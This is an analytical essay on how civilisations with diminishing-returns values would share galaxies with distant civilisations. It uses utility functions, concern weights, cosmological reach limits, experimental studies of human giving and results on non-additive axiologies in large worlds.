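# How agents with diminishing-returns values should weigh the welfare of distant civilisations when they allocate resources

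## The decision and its terms

A small body of work studies how an agent should divide resources between its own aims and the welfare of others when the agent is a civilisation, the resources are whole galaxies, and the possible recipients are other civilisations, most of which it will never meet. The answer depends heavily on whether the agent has diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of resources adds less to what it values than the unit before.

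Suppose a civilisation controls ten billion galaxies. Its members live about as long and as well as they wish, and the first few million galaxies were enough for most of what it wanted to do. It has seen other civilisations through its telescopes, or has inferred that a universe this large must contain some. Would it share with them, and how large would its share be? A civilisation's share is the fraction of the resources it controls that it gives to, leaves for or spends on other civilisations. If it cares about their welfare to some degree, how does that concern combine with the diminishing returns on its own aims?

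### The shape of the value function

A value function assigns a number to each amount of resources, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Marginal value is the value that the next unit of resources adds. It is constant under a linear value function and falls with each further unit under a sublinear one, such as a square root or a logarithm. A bounded value function never exceeds some fixed value, however many resources the agent uses. The illustrative curves below each start at a value of 1 for one unit.

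| Value function | 1 unit | 10 units | 100 units | 1,000 units | Added by the 1,001st unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: x | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Square root: √x | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 31.6 | 0.016 |
| Logarithmic: log₂(1 + x) | 1 | 3.5 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 0.0014 |
| Capped at 10: 10x/(x + 9) | 1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 0.00009 |

At 1,000 units, the logarithm and the capped function have almost the same value. At a million units, the logarithm is about 20, while the capped function is still just under 10. An agent that gives away half of its 1,000 units loses 50% of its value under the linear function, 29% under the square root, 10% under the logarithm and less than 1% under the capped function.

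*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) sorts moral views by the same curves to ask how easily humanity could reach a near-best future. It sets aside functions that are sublinear but unbounded, such as the square root and the logarithm. Forethought, the research organisation that published the essay, explains why in the notes. With such a function, the value of one region depends on what exists elsewhere, as with a bounded function, and the agent would still trade a guaranteed good future for a tiny chance of an enormous one, as with a linear function. These are objections to the square root and the logarithm as moral theories, but they don't rule out agents with such values.

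Some evidence suggests that returns diminish. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) cites findings that in wealthy nations, more material resources often add little to human well-being, and that the productivity of research declines. It also considers an agent that wants one particular outcome and sets several independent processes to work on it. If each process succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of n processes succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one half, ten processes give a probability of 99.9%. The paper calls these returns logarithmic, but they are bounded, because the probability cannot exceed 1.

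Most of this evidence concerns resources as a means. Forethought distinguishes the usefulness of goods, which diminishes at most familiar scales, from the value of the ends they serve. A total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's well-being, can accept that a tenth house does little for its owner and still hold that a second happy planet is worth as much as the first. For this person, value is roughly linear in the number of galaxies, because new galaxies can support new people. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper about why advanced civilisations might be hard to see, similarly argues that if the goal is happy minds or knowledge, total value always rises with resources, possibly faster than in proportion. But value can keep rising by smaller and smaller amounts, so the claim that nearly every goal benefits from more resources leaves open how much the last galaxy adds.

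### Diminishing returns and attitudes to risk

A curve that flattens can also describe an agent that dislikes gambling. Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to measure value. They set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, where "best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. The value of another future is the probability p at which the agent would be indifferent between that future for certain and a gamble that yields the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise.

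Suppose an agent is indifferent between 25 galaxies for certain and a coin toss between 100 galaxies and none. A square-root utility function fits this choice, since half of √100 equals √25. But the agent could be indifferent for two different reasons. It might think the last 75 galaxies add only as much value as the first 25, or it might value every galaxy equally but be unwilling to risk so much on a coin toss.

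In expected-utility theory, if an agent's preferences over gambles are complete, transitive, continuous and independent of irrelevant additions, the agent maximises the expected value of some function. The agent's choices among gambles determine that function except for its zero point and unit. We can't tell from those choices why the function curves, so the theory represents both agents by the same curve.

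The two agents choose differently when they can share and the outcome is certain. Suppose each thinks a galaxy in other hands is half as good as one in its own. The cautious agent adds half the number of galaxies the others hold to the number it holds, and takes the square root of the total. Every transfer lowers the total, so it keeps all it has. The agent with diminishing returns takes the square root of its own holdings and adds half the square root of the others' holdings. If the others have nothing, giving them a first galaxy adds far more to this sum than losing that galaxy subtracts, so the agent gives some away. But if the others have nothing and can receive nothing, the two agents make the same choices among gambles over their own galaxies.

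Caution can also come from outside the value function. Forethought points out that someone may hold a linear view of value and add a separate rule against extreme gambles.

### Terminal and instrumental reasons to give

Diminishing returns reduce what an agent loses by giving resources away, but they don't give it a reason to do so. An agent that cares only about its own returns will keep the last galaxy it acquires, even if that galaxy adds very little value. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson 2022) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom making this point about a superintelligence whose goals concern only its home planet. Such an agent could use distant resources to compute better plans for the planet and to fortify it, so it might keep acquiring them even under steeply diminishing returns.

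So the agent needs a reason to give up resources. One candidate is terminal concern, which means caring about another's welfare for its own sake. The concern weight, k, is how much the agent values a benefit to another civilisation relative to an equal benefit to its own aims. The other candidate is an instrumental reason: the agent gives because it expects something back, as in trade, or because it wants to avoid a fight. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) describes how such a fight could start. Extraterrestrials who value civilisations for their own sake might attack a rapidly expanding one to protect the rest. An expanding civilisation that feared such an attack would have a selfish reason to leave room for others.

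Whether an agent's terminal concern favours existing civilisations depends as much on what the concern is for as on how strong it is. The same paper considers extraterrestrials who value lives intrinsically and might destroy humanity because they could support more lives with its resources. Extraterrestrials who valued the number or diversity of civilisations would usually have a reason to spare humanity.

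### Who is within reach

The expansion of the universe is accelerating, which puts most galaxies permanently out of reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates that a signal leaving Earth today can reach only galaxies that now lie within 16.5 billion light years. He calls this region the affectable universe and estimates that it contains 17.5 billion galaxies. He rounds this to 20 billion to reflect the uncertainty, and Moorhouse and MacAskill use the rounded figure. The observable universe holds about 400 billion galaxies, so humanity can affect less than 5% of them. *A Map of the Universe* gives a similar proportion for stars. Radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ of the roughly 6 × 10²² stars in the observable universe.

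These limits apply to travel at light speed. Spacecraft that average a tenth of that speed could reach only a thousandth as much matter, or about 20 million galaxies. A civilisation starting from Earth today would have to average nearly 80% of light speed to collect ten billion galaxies. All the figures assume the standard cosmological model, in which the universe's expansion accelerates indefinitely.

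Ord's distances imply three situations for a civilisation that exists at the same cosmic time as humanity. If it lies within 16.5 billion light years, humanity can affect it. Between 16.5 and 33 billion light years, neither civilisation can affect the other's home, but there are galaxies that both could settle. Beyond 33 billion light years, there is no place that both can affect from now on.

An agent may also be able to help civilisations that can never reply to it. A message can bring a reply only from within half the radius of the affectable universe, a region of around 2 billion galaxies. Olson calculates that if a civilisation's colonies spread at about 26% of light speed, those in half of the final volume can never send a signal home. That fraction rises to seven eighths as the speed approaches that of light. He concludes that Bostrom's home-bound superintelligence would stop where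 colonies can no longer signal home, since the returns beyond that boundary are exactly zero. An agent that values distant lives for their own sake has no such reason to stop. Olson compares those lives to great-great-grandchildren, who will never support their ancestors in old age but whom people still want to benefit.

### Three forms of sharing

A civilisation can transfer resources by giving up galaxies it already holds or by shipping energy and equipment to the recipient. Both require physical access, and how much the giver loses depends on what each side wants. *Stratified Utopia* describes a possible division in which the resources near Earth go to ordinary human values, and distant galaxies and the far future go to more exotic ones, so that each set of values is 99% satisfied. When preferences differ that much, a civilisation can hand over a large share and lose very little of what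 it values.

A civilisation can also leave resources unclaimed. This helps another civilisation only if the other can reach those resources, which rules out everyone more than 33 billion light years away. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention other possible motives for restraint, including environmentalist and suffering-focused views on which the best outcome might be to keep most of the accessible cosmos as a permanent nature preserve. But somebody would have to defend the preserve. Forethought raises the possibility that aliens would settle what humanity leaves, and that their civilisation might carry a greater risk of a very bad future.

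Lastly, a civilisation can keep its galaxies and use some of them to make what others value. This is the only form of sharing that could benefit a civilisation permanently out of reach, because no ship or signal has to arrive. It works only if the recipients care about things wherever they exist. For example, a civilisation that wants as many flourishing cultures as possible benefits when a stranger creates one on the far side of the universe, but a civilisation that wants only its own planet to be safe does not.

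### The case against leaving anything unused

In 2003 Bostrom set out a well-known objection to leaving galaxies empty, which he called astronomical waste. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, and an advanced civilisation could have used it to support lives worth living. On his most conservative assumptions, with ten billion biological humans around each star, every second of delay in settling the local supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives. He concluded that preventing extinction matters far more than settling quickly, because a delay of millions of years would lose only a small proportion of the total. Ord's estimates support this conclusion. About three galaxies become unreachable each year, which is only one part in five billion of the affectable universe.

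The argument holds only if value keeps growing with scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that on a linear view an ideal society confined to the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value, assuming that nobody else would put the other galaxies to very good use. With one galaxy as the unit, the illustrative curves in the table give much larger fractions: about one part in 140,000 on the square root, 3% on the logarithm and 10% on the capped function. These figures assume that value depends only on the agent's own galaxies. If returns diminish in the total for the whole universe instead, one civilisation's contribution may be too small for its returns to diminish noticeably. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* gives another reason to question the size of the loss. Other universes might contain far more resources than this one, and a total utilitarian might then reason as if it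 had already traded away influence here for influence there.

Bostrom anticipated part of the objection from diminishing returns. He allowed that some components of the good, such as diversity, might yield less and less as a population grows, but argued that his conclusion survives if at least one significant component keeps adding up. Suppose an agent's values are the logarithm in the table plus a linear term with a weight of one millionth. At a single galaxy, the linear term is negligible. At 20 billion galaxies, it contributes 20,000, compared with 34 from the logarithm. From about 1.4 million galaxies onward, it accounts for most of what each new galaxy adds. This agent would seem easily satisfied at any scale humans have experienced, but would still object to giving away most of the affectable universe.

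## How diminishing returns set the size of the share

The simplest version of the decision has one giver and one recipient, and the recipient starts with nothing. The giver controls R galaxies, keeps x and gives away y, so x + y = R. The function u(x) is the value the giver gets from the galaxies it keeps, and w(y) is the benefit the recipient gets from the rest. The giver counts that benefit at its concern weight, k, and chooses the division that makes this sum as large as possible:

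u(x) + k·w(y)

Economists use the same sum to study how people share money. In *Altruism or Diminishing Marginal Utility?*, Gauriot, Heger and Slonim (2018) weight the giver's own payoff by 1 − α and the other person's by α, which is equivalent to a concern weight of α/(1 − α).

### Why the last galaxy decides

Suppose the giver has a division in mind and considers handing over one more galaxy. It would lose the marginal value of that galaxy to itself, u′(x), and gain the marginal benefit to the recipient, weighted by its concern, k·w′(y). If the gain is larger than the loss, it should hand the galaxy over. If the loss is larger, it has already given too much. It has no reason to change the division only when the last galaxy is worth the same in both uses:

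u′(x) = k·w′(y)

Economists call this the first-order condition, and sometimes no division meets it. If the first galaxy given would add less value than the last galaxy kept, the giver keeps everything. If even the giver's last galaxy would add more value with the recipient, the giver gives everything away.

When k is zero, the right-hand side is zero, so diminishing returns alone give no reason to share. With the capped function 10x/(x + 9) from the earlier table, the 20-billionth galaxy adds only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ to a value of almost 10, but a giver with k = 0 still keeps it.

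Even a very small concern changes this. If k is one millionth, and both the giver's aims and the recipient's benefit follow that capped function, the giver hands over 0.1% of 20 billion galaxies, or about 20 million.

### When both curves have the same shape

If both functions are linear, a galaxy is always worth 1 to the giver if kept and k if given to the recipient. The giver therefore keeps everything if k is below 1, gives everything away if k is above 1, and is indifferent to how the galaxies are divided if k equals 1.

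If both functions are logarithms, marginal value is 1/x for the giver and k/y for the recipient. These are equal when y = k·x, so the share is k/(1 + k), or 0.99% when k = 0.01. The share does not depend on R, so a giver with a thousand galaxies gives the same fraction as one with 20 billion.

The power form x^a + k·y^a, with a between 0 and 1, covers the cases between the line and the logarithm. The square root has a = ½. Setting the marginal values equal gives

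y/x = k^(1/(1 − a))

For square roots, the ratio of what the giver gives to what it keeps is k², so with k = 0.01 it gives one galaxy for every 10,000 it keeps. With the same k and a = 0.9, which makes the value function nearly a straight line, the ratio is 10⁻²⁰. If each galaxy has 100 billion stars, the recipient would get about 20 stars out of 20 billion galaxies.

These differences arise because marginal value falls at different rates. With k = 0.01, the giver stops giving when the next galaxy would do the recipient 100 times as much good as it does the giver. Under a logarithm, marginal value is inversely proportional to holdings, so the giver stops when it has 100 times as much as the recipient. Under a square root, marginal value is inversely proportional to the square root of holdings, so the giver stops when it has 10,000 times as much. Under the capped function, marginal value is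 roughly inversely proportional to the square of holdings, so the giver stops when it has about 10 times as much.

A giver with k = 0.01 and capped functions on both sides gives away about 9% of its resources. Curves that flatten even faster push the division closer to an even split, for any k above zero. But with the same curve on both sides and k below 1, the share given away never exceeds half.

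The logarithm in these formulas falls without limit as holdings approach zero, so a recipient with nothing is infinitely badly off and every giver with any concern for it gives something. The function log₂(1 + x) from the earlier table doesn't fall without limit. With k = 0.01 and that function for both giver and recipient, the giver gives nothing until it has more than 99 galaxies. It gives about 0.9% at 1,000 galaxies, and at 20 billion its share is virtually the same as under the simple formula.

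### When the curves differ

A giver's returns from helping others need not diminish at the same rate as the returns from its own aims. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) is mainly about coordination among many people, but it also works through several combinations of returns for a single holder who divides resources between private aims and goods that everyone values. In one example, the holder's private aims gain nothing after the first unit of resources, while its concern for others is linear with a weight below 1. This holder keeps one unit and gives up the rest.

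A logarithm for the giver's own aims has almost the same effect. If concern is linear, the giver keeps galaxies until the next one adds only k to its own aims, which happens at 1/k galaxies. With k = 0.01, it keeps 100 and gives away the rest, however many there are. If the giver's own aims are linear and its concern is logarithmic, it instead gives away k galaxies, here one hundredth of a galaxy, and keeps the rest.

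Every case in the table uses k = 0.01 and R = 20 billion, the rounded estimate for the affectable universe. All the entries are illustrations.

| Giver's own aims | Concern for the recipient | Galaxies the recipient gets | Share | The share as R grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | 0 | 0% | stays at 0% |
| Square root | Square root | 2 million | 0.01% | stays the same |
| Logarithm | Logarithm | 198 million | 0.99% | stays the same |
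| Capped, 10x/(x + 9) | Capped, same form | 1.8 billion | 9.1% | levels off at 9.1% |
| Linear | Logarithm | 0.01 | 0.00000000005% | falls towards 0% |
| Square root | Logarithm | 2,800 | 0.000014% | falls towards 0% |
| Logarithm | Square root | 19.97 billion | 99.9% | rises towards 100% |
| Logarithm | Linear | all but 100 | nearly 100% | rises towards 100% |
| Flat after 1 galaxy | Linear | all but 1 | nearly 100% | rises towards 100% |

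With the same concern weight k, an agent may give distant civilisations anything from none of its resources to almost all of them. The share depends mostly on whether returns diminish faster for the agent's own aims or for its concern for others. As its resources grow, the agent ends up giving nearly everything away if returns on its own aims diminish faster, and keeping nearly everything if returns on its concern do. The weight k determines the share only when both diminish at the same rate.

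In the mixed rows, k has a different meaning. When both functions have the same form, k compares the same kind of gain for giver and recipient, and measuring resources in stars instead of galaxies wouldn't change the result. When one function is a logarithm and the other is linear, k compares a galaxy for the recipient with a proportional increase in the giver's own holdings, so its size depends on the unit. A giver with linear concern and a k of 10⁻¹⁰ per galaxy would keep 10 billion galaxies and give away 10 billion. At 10⁻¹¹ it would give nothing. The share it gives away approaches 100% only if its holdings are large enough, and the affectable universe may not be.

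What happens as resources grow without limit can also be a poor guide to the share at realistic resource levels when the two curves are nearly alike. Suppose the giver's own aims follow a power of 0.5 and its concern a power of 0.6, again with k = 0.01. Concern flattens more slowly, so the share approaches 100% as resources grow without limit. But at 20 billion galaxies the share is only about 0.6%, and it doesn't reach half until around 3 × 10¹⁹ galaxies, more than a billion times as many as humanity could ever affect.

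An agent's own aims can also have several parts. In Forethought's main example, a person values personal comforts at the square root of what she spends on them, simulations of herself at 0.025 per dollar, and a good that everyone values at 5 × 10⁻¹² per dollar. If she alone controls 100 trillion dollars, she spends $400 on comforts, because at that point the next dollar of comfort adds only 0.025. She spends the rest on simulations and nothing on the shared good. Her steeply diminishing returns on comfort don't make her generous, because she always values another dollar of simulations more than another dollar of the shared good. Linear values dominate at large scales, as in the earlier example of a logarithm plus a tiny linear term, so the size of the share depends on whether an agent's linear values concern itself or others.

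### More than one recipient

Suppose there are N recipients, all starting with nothing, and the giver adds a separate term for each one. The condition for the last galaxy then holds for each recipient. With logarithmic values, each recipient gets k times what the giver keeps, so together they get a share of Nk/(1 + Nk). With the power form, the giver hands over N·k^(1/(1 − a)) times what it keeps. The next table shows the total share the giver hands over when k = 0.01.

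| Recipients | Both square roots | Both logarithms | Both capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% | 9% |
| 100 | 1% | 50% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 91% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 99% | 99.9% |

If both functions are logarithmic, a giver that values another civilisation's benefit at a hundredth of its own would therefore give away half of its galaxies to 100 such civilisations. With 1,000 recipients and 20 billion galaxies, the giver would keep about 1.8 billion and give each recipient about 18 million. If both functions are linear and k is below 1, the giver keeps everything regardless of the number of recipients, because it values a galaxy it keeps more than one it gives to any of them.

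These figures are based on the assumption that a thousand recipients matter a thousand times as much as one. Andreoni (2007), in *Giving gifts to groups*, tested whether people's concern grows this way. He asked 120 people to make 24 decisions about dividing tokens between themselves and a group, varying the cost of giving and the number of recipients from one to nine. Giving $1 each to two people would be worth twice as much as giving $1 to one person if the giver cared only about the total received, and the same if the giver cared only about the average. Most people fell between these extremes, though some came close to one or the other. For the average giver, the value of giving each person a fixed amount grew with the number of recipients to the power of 0.68, so doubling the group made the gift worth about 60% more.

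If a civilisation's concern grew at that rate, a thousand recipients would count as about 110, and the logarithmic giver would give away 52% instead of 91%. The rate comes from laboratory groups of up to nine people, which is weak evidence about a thousand civilisations, so the calculation only shows how much the share depends on how concern grows with the number of recipients. The share falls further if the giver takes a single logarithm of the total that all recipients receive. The share then stays at 1% however many recipients there are, because the giver cares about how much they have between them and has no further reason to help an additional civilisation.

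### What a small share is worth

A small share can still be a very large gift. The square-root giver in the table hands over only 0.01%, but that gives 2 million galaxies to a recipient that had none. If the recipient's welfare follows log₂(1 + x), those galaxies are worth 21 to it, about three fifths of the 34 it would get from all 20 billion galaxies in the affectable universe. Even the hundredth of a galaxy from the giver with linear aims and logarithmic concern would contain around a billion stars.

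*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* uses this feature of logarithms to argue that rivals have less reason to fight when total resources are about to grow enormously. In its example, two parties divide a total that has become 1,000 times larger. If each started with half of the old total, one that got only 10% of the new total would still have 200 times what it began with. The essay concludes that the difference between taking 50% and taking 90% then looks small beside the gain from either.

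On a logarithmic function, though, the step from 50% to 90% adds the same value before and after the growth. It becomes smaller only relative to everything else the party has gained. Similarly, a logarithmic giver loses as much value by giving away 1% at 20 billion galaxies as at a thousand, so the share it gives doesn't rise as it gets richer.

*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* acknowledges in a note that most people would be much keener to double an income of $100,000 than to double a windfall of $100 million, although a logarithm assigns the two the same value. The essay takes this to mean that the value of an outcome depends on the position from which someone looks at it. But the example also fits a function that flattens faster than a logarithm at great wealth. On that reading, a civilisation with k = 0.01 would give a share closer to the 9% for capped functions than to the 1% for logarithms.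 The example doesn't show which reading is right, and the amounts given under the two differ by more than a billion galaxies.

### Are the two terms separate?

The model adds one term for the giver and one for the recipient, so how much another galaxy helps the giver's own aims doesn't depend on what the recipient has. This assumption doesn't hold for the cautious agent described earlier, which takes one square root of the total of its own and others' weighted holdings and never gives anything away.

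Some people's choices break it as well. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) asked 176 students to divide tokens between themselves and a stranger. The tokens were often worth more to one person than to the other. All but three students passed, or came very close to passing, the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which tests whether a person's choices are consistent enough for some value function to explain them. Just under 23% always kept everything, which is the case of k = 0. Another 6% always gave the tokens to whoever would get more money from them, which fits two linear functions with equal weight.

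But 14% divided the money exactly equally every time. The natural interpretation is that these students valued only the smaller of the two payoffs. An extra dollar for themselves was then worth nothing unless the stranger got one too, so the value of each person's payoff can't be a separate term. The power form also approaches an even split as both curves flatten ever faster, so the model can come close to these choices without describing the motive.

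In one session, Andreoni and Miller also fixed how the tokens were divided and let students choose how much money each token was worth, from nothing to ten cents. A lower value meant less money for both the student and the stranger, so nobody with a positive concern weight should choose less than ten cents. Some students did when the stranger held many more tokens than they did. The researchers found such preferences in 23% of subjects, whose concern for the stranger depended on who was ahead. A civilisation with such preferences might help a weaker neighbour but stop, or even turn hostile, once the neighbour threatened to overtake it.

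### Why the share doesn't reveal the concern weight

Even if the terms are separate, an observer can't tell how much a civilisation cares about others just from how much it gives. A share of 1% fits a concern weight of about 0.01 if both functions are logarithms, 0.1 if they are square roots and 0.0001 if they are capped. A civilisation that gives generously might care very little about others, because keeping the extra resources would add even less to its own goals.

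Researchers who study human giving face the same problem. Gauriot and colleagues simulated thousands of choices by givers who put equal weight on themselves and the other person (α = 0.5). They then estimated α from these choices with the usual method, which assumes that value flattens equally fast on both sides. The method overestimated the givers' altruism when their own value flattened faster, in one case by 47.5%, and underestimated it when their own value flattened more slowly.

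The error was large enough to make equally altruistic groups look different. In one simulation, the groups differed only in how quickly their own returns diminished, but the estimates of α were 0.69 and 0.22. In another, the researchers gave one group an extra $20 and left this out of the estimate. That group then looked more altruistic, with an estimated α of 0.62, although its concern was the same. By the same logic, an observer who compared civilisations by their shares would tend to judge richer ones more altruistic, even if their concern was the same.

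How quickly concern flattens may also depend on the motive for giving. Gauriot and colleagues note that economists have represented pure altruism, or concern for how recipients fare, with a linear function, on the grounds that there is nearly always more need to meet. For "warm glow", the satisfaction of having given, economists have used a curve that flattens quickly, because a first gift may provide most of it. In the table above, this is the difference between giving away almost everything and giving away very little. However, the argument for linear altruism works best when the gift is small compared with the need. A $100 donation to a poor country doesn't noticeably reduce the need there, but a giver with billions of galaxies might meet all of a recipient's needs and still have most of the galaxies left.

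### Do people give fixed fractions?

Forethought reports that people today typically spend a fixed fraction of their resources on goods they value for others' sake, regardless of price. As evidence, it says that people who learn that some charities do far more good per dollar than they had thought rarely give much more of their money. If this is right, it seems to favour the logarithmic case, in which the share is also fixed. The essay cites no data for this pattern.

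A share that stays the same as people get richer would not be enough to show that their values are logarithmic, because square roots and every other power also predict it, as long as both sides have the same one. Logarithms differ in how spending responds to the price of giving, which is how much the giver must spend for the recipient to gain one unit. For example, if half the energy in a shipment is lost on the way, the price is 2. Under logarithms, the giver spends the same amount when the price doubles, and the recipient gets half as much. Under square roots, the giver spends about half as much, and the recipient gets about a quarter as much. Under the capped functions, the giver spends about 40% more, which makes up for some of the loss.

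In experiments that vary the price of giving, the fraction people give changes. In Andreoni and Miller's study, students passed on 32% of their tokens when giving a dollar cost them 33 cents, and 20% when it cost them three dollars. Eckel (2021), reviewing that study and its influence in *Giving according to GARP*, describes transfers as responding to price and endowment much as purchases do.

Averages can hide people who do follow the rule, so Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, had each of 76 students make 50 choices at different prices. They excluded students who were almost entirely selfish or too inconsistent, and fitted a version of the power form to the other 45. Only five spent a fixed fraction regardless of price, as the logarithmic case predicts. Another 22 kept a larger fraction for themselves when giving became more expensive, which fits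 powers between 0 and 1. Fourteen kept a smaller fraction, which fits curves that flatten faster than a logarithm. Of the remaining four, who were close to the extremes, two treated the other person's money as equivalent to their own and two insisted on near-equality.

These experiments count against the claim that people ignore price, but they provide little evidence about how people would divide galaxies. Andreoni and Miller's simplest divisions involved only six to ten dollars, and the share didn't clearly rise or fall over that range. Students have other money, so the tenth dollar is worth practically as much to them as the first, and diminishing returns to wealth can't explain why they split ten dollars with a stranger. Their choices probably show what they think is a fair way to divide a windfall, which could be quite different from how they would divide resources after meeting nearly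 all their own needs.

Fixed fractions can also arise without diminishing returns. A note to Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* models a person as two agents who bargain over her budget, one concerned only with her private aims and the other only with shared goods. Nash bargaining, a standard solution to such problems, picks the division that maximises the product of the two agents' gains. If both agents value resources linearly and have equal power, they split the budget in half. A person whose values were the sum of two equally weighted logarithms would choose the same split, because maximising a product is the same as maximising a sum of logarithms. If the private agent has a logarithmic function and the other a linear one, the shared goods get a growing fraction as the budget grows. For example, if the private agent's function is log(1 + x), the shared goods would get 84%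 of a thousand galaxies and 95% of 20 billion. This is less extreme than in the simple sum, where the giver with logarithmic aims keeps only 100 galaxies at any scale.

*Moral public goods*, an earlier essay on why people fund such goods, doubts that any weighing of consequences describes ordinary giving. If it did, the essay argues, people who give small amounts to distant strangers would have to care about themselves either over 10 million times as much as about any other individual, or less than 1% as much as about everyone else combined. It finds neither believable. It argues that people chip in to a better world much as they chip in to a local park, although their own contribution changes too little for them to care about the effect. One reader replied that the dilemma is a problem for total utilitarianism, not for every view that judges actions by their consequences.

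A logarithm of the person's own gift would avoid the dilemma. With k = 0.01, she would give a steady 1% however many strangers there were. But she would then value the size of her gift rather than the strangers' welfare. Forethought points out that the bargaining model has the same feature, since it counts only the person's own spending on the shared good, not how much of the good exists. This makes no difference when there is one giver and the recipient starts with nothing, because everything the recipient has comes from the giver. But if the recipient has galaxies of its own or another donor, a giver that cares about the recipient's welfare has less reason to help, while one that cares about the size of its own gift gives as much as before.

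## What the returns diminish in: one's own holdings, the universe's total, or lives of one kind

An agent's choices depend on the input to its value function as well as the function's shape. The formulas for the size of the share apply one function to the galaxies the giver keeps and another to the galaxies the recipient gets. An agent might instead value the total amount of flourishing in the universe, or the number of lives of each kind.

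Suppose an agent fills 20 billion galaxies with good lives and its value follows log₂(1 + x). If x is the number of galaxies it fills itself, the last one adds about one 14-billionth as much value as the first. If x also includes galaxies filled by other civilisations, and there are a million times as many of those, the last one adds 99.9999% as much as the first. If the agent applies the curve to each kind of life separately, the value of the last galaxy depends on whether it contains more lives of the same kind or lives of a new kind.

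### The universe's total

An agent has universe-wide values if it assigns value to the state of the whole universe, whoever brought that state about. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that such an agent's returns hardly diminish in practice, even if there is an upper limit on how good the universe can be. On leading cosmological theories, the universe is far larger than the part humans can observe, and may be infinite, so it very probably contains a vast number of other civilisations. One civilisation can change the total by only a tiny proportion, and a smooth curve relating value to resources is almost straight over a short enough stretch. Value therefore rises almost in proportion to the resources one civilisation uses, although the curve flattens over the universe as a whole.

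In the illustration with a million times as many galaxies elsewhere, an agent that uses half of its galaxies gets almost exactly half the gain it would get from using all of them. If the universe were otherwise empty, the same logarithm would give the agent 97% of the value of using them all.

This brings back the long-shot gambles that many people adopt bounded functions to avoid. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people living in and around the solar system. On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is much better than this utopia for certain. An agent with a low enough bound would refuse the gamble if it were alone in the universe, but would accept it if there were enough welfare elsewhere, because its value function would then be almost linear over everything humanity could add.

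The argument works only if the curve's slope changes little over the amount one civilisation can add. This is true of the logarithm, the square root and the capped function 10x/(x + 9) when the total is large. It is not true of a curve that closes half of the remaining distance to its limit with every billion galaxies. On that curve, marginal value falls by a factor of about a million between the first and the last of 20 billion galaxies, however large the background is. An agent with this curve would still have diminishing returns, but it would have almost nothing left to gain, because other civilisations would already have brought the universe extremely close to the limit.

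When outcomes are certain, an agent that values a single total can divide its galaxies without knowing the shape of its value curve. Any rising function of the total is highest when the total is highest, so each galaxy should go to whoever would add more to the total with it. If a galaxy would support 10% more well-being in the recipient's hands, the agent gives it away. A recipient with nothing may be able to do far more with its first galaxy than the agent can with its 20-billionth. The agent would then give galaxies away until the next one would add the same amount to the total in either's hands. It can therefore have reason to share even when it is far from sated.

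### Averages and equality against a large background

Additive theories, such as total utilitarianism, give each life its own value and rank outcomes by the sum. Some other universe-wide theories make the value a new life adds depend on everyone else's welfare. Average utilitarianism, for example, ranks outcomes by average welfare, and egalitarian theories rank them partly by how equally welfare is distributed.

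Tarsney and Thomas (2024) prove in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that this distinction makes little practical difference if the background population is large enough. The background population is every being whose existence and welfare the choice doesn't affect. As it grows, many non-additive theories come to rank the options the same way as some additive theory. They credit Carl Shulman with an informal version of the argument in a 2014 blog post.

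The proof is simplest for average utilitarianism. Suppose the background contains N people with an average welfare of c, and an option adds n people with an average welfare of w. The overall average then changes by

n(w − c)/(n + N)

If N is much larger than n, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the best option has the largest n(w − c). This is the rule of critical-level utilitarianism, in which each life counts for the amount by which its welfare exceeds a fixed level. Here that level is c, the average welfare of the background.

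In Tarsney and Thomas's opening example, ten billion people have a welfare of 1. One option raises them all to 2, and the other adds new people with a welfare of 1.5. With no background population, an average utilitarian prefers the first option however many people the second adds. If the second adds a trillion, then by the paper's threshold, a background population of about 3.5 billion with an average welfare of zero is enough to reverse the choice.

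The results for the other theories are similar, except that geometric rank-discounting, in the last row, doesn't approach any additive theory.

| Theory | How it ranks populations | What it approaches as the background grows |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | By average welfare | Critical-level utilitarianism |
| Variable-value views | By average welfare times a bounded, concave function of population size | Critical-level utilitarianism |
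| Two-factor egalitarianism | By total or average welfare, minus a penalty for inequality | Prioritarianism, or a close relative, in which benefits to the worse off count for more |
| Rank-discounting with a floor | By total welfare, with less weight on the better off but never less than a fixed minimum | Total utilitarianism |
| Geometric rank-discounting | By total welfare, with weights that shrink towards zero for the better off | Absolute priority for the worse off |

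Variable-value views are the closest of these to the idea of diminishing returns to additional lives. They use a function of population size that may be almost linear for small populations but approaches a limit for large ones. Once a large background population has brought the function close to its limit, new people matter mainly through their effect on average welfare, and that effect is proportional to their number.

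These results all require finite populations whose value depends only on how many lives there are at each level of welfare. The results for the average and variable-value views also require the background's average welfare to stay the same as the background grows. The results for the egalitarian views require its whole distribution of welfare to stay the same, and the measure of inequality must vary smoothly with that distribution. Rank-discounting with a floor approaches total utilitarianism only if nobody the choice affects is worse off than the worst-off person in the background. The background size needed depends on the options. Tarsney and Thomas give an exact threshold for average utilitarianism, but no general threshold exists for variable-value views, because the function of population size could stay nearly linear up to any number.

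Under geometric rank-discounting, adding one excellent life can make the universe worse if enough people elsewhere live slightly better lives. The loss can be so large that no number of even better lives would compensate for it. Tarsney and Thomas regard this as a serious objection to the theory.

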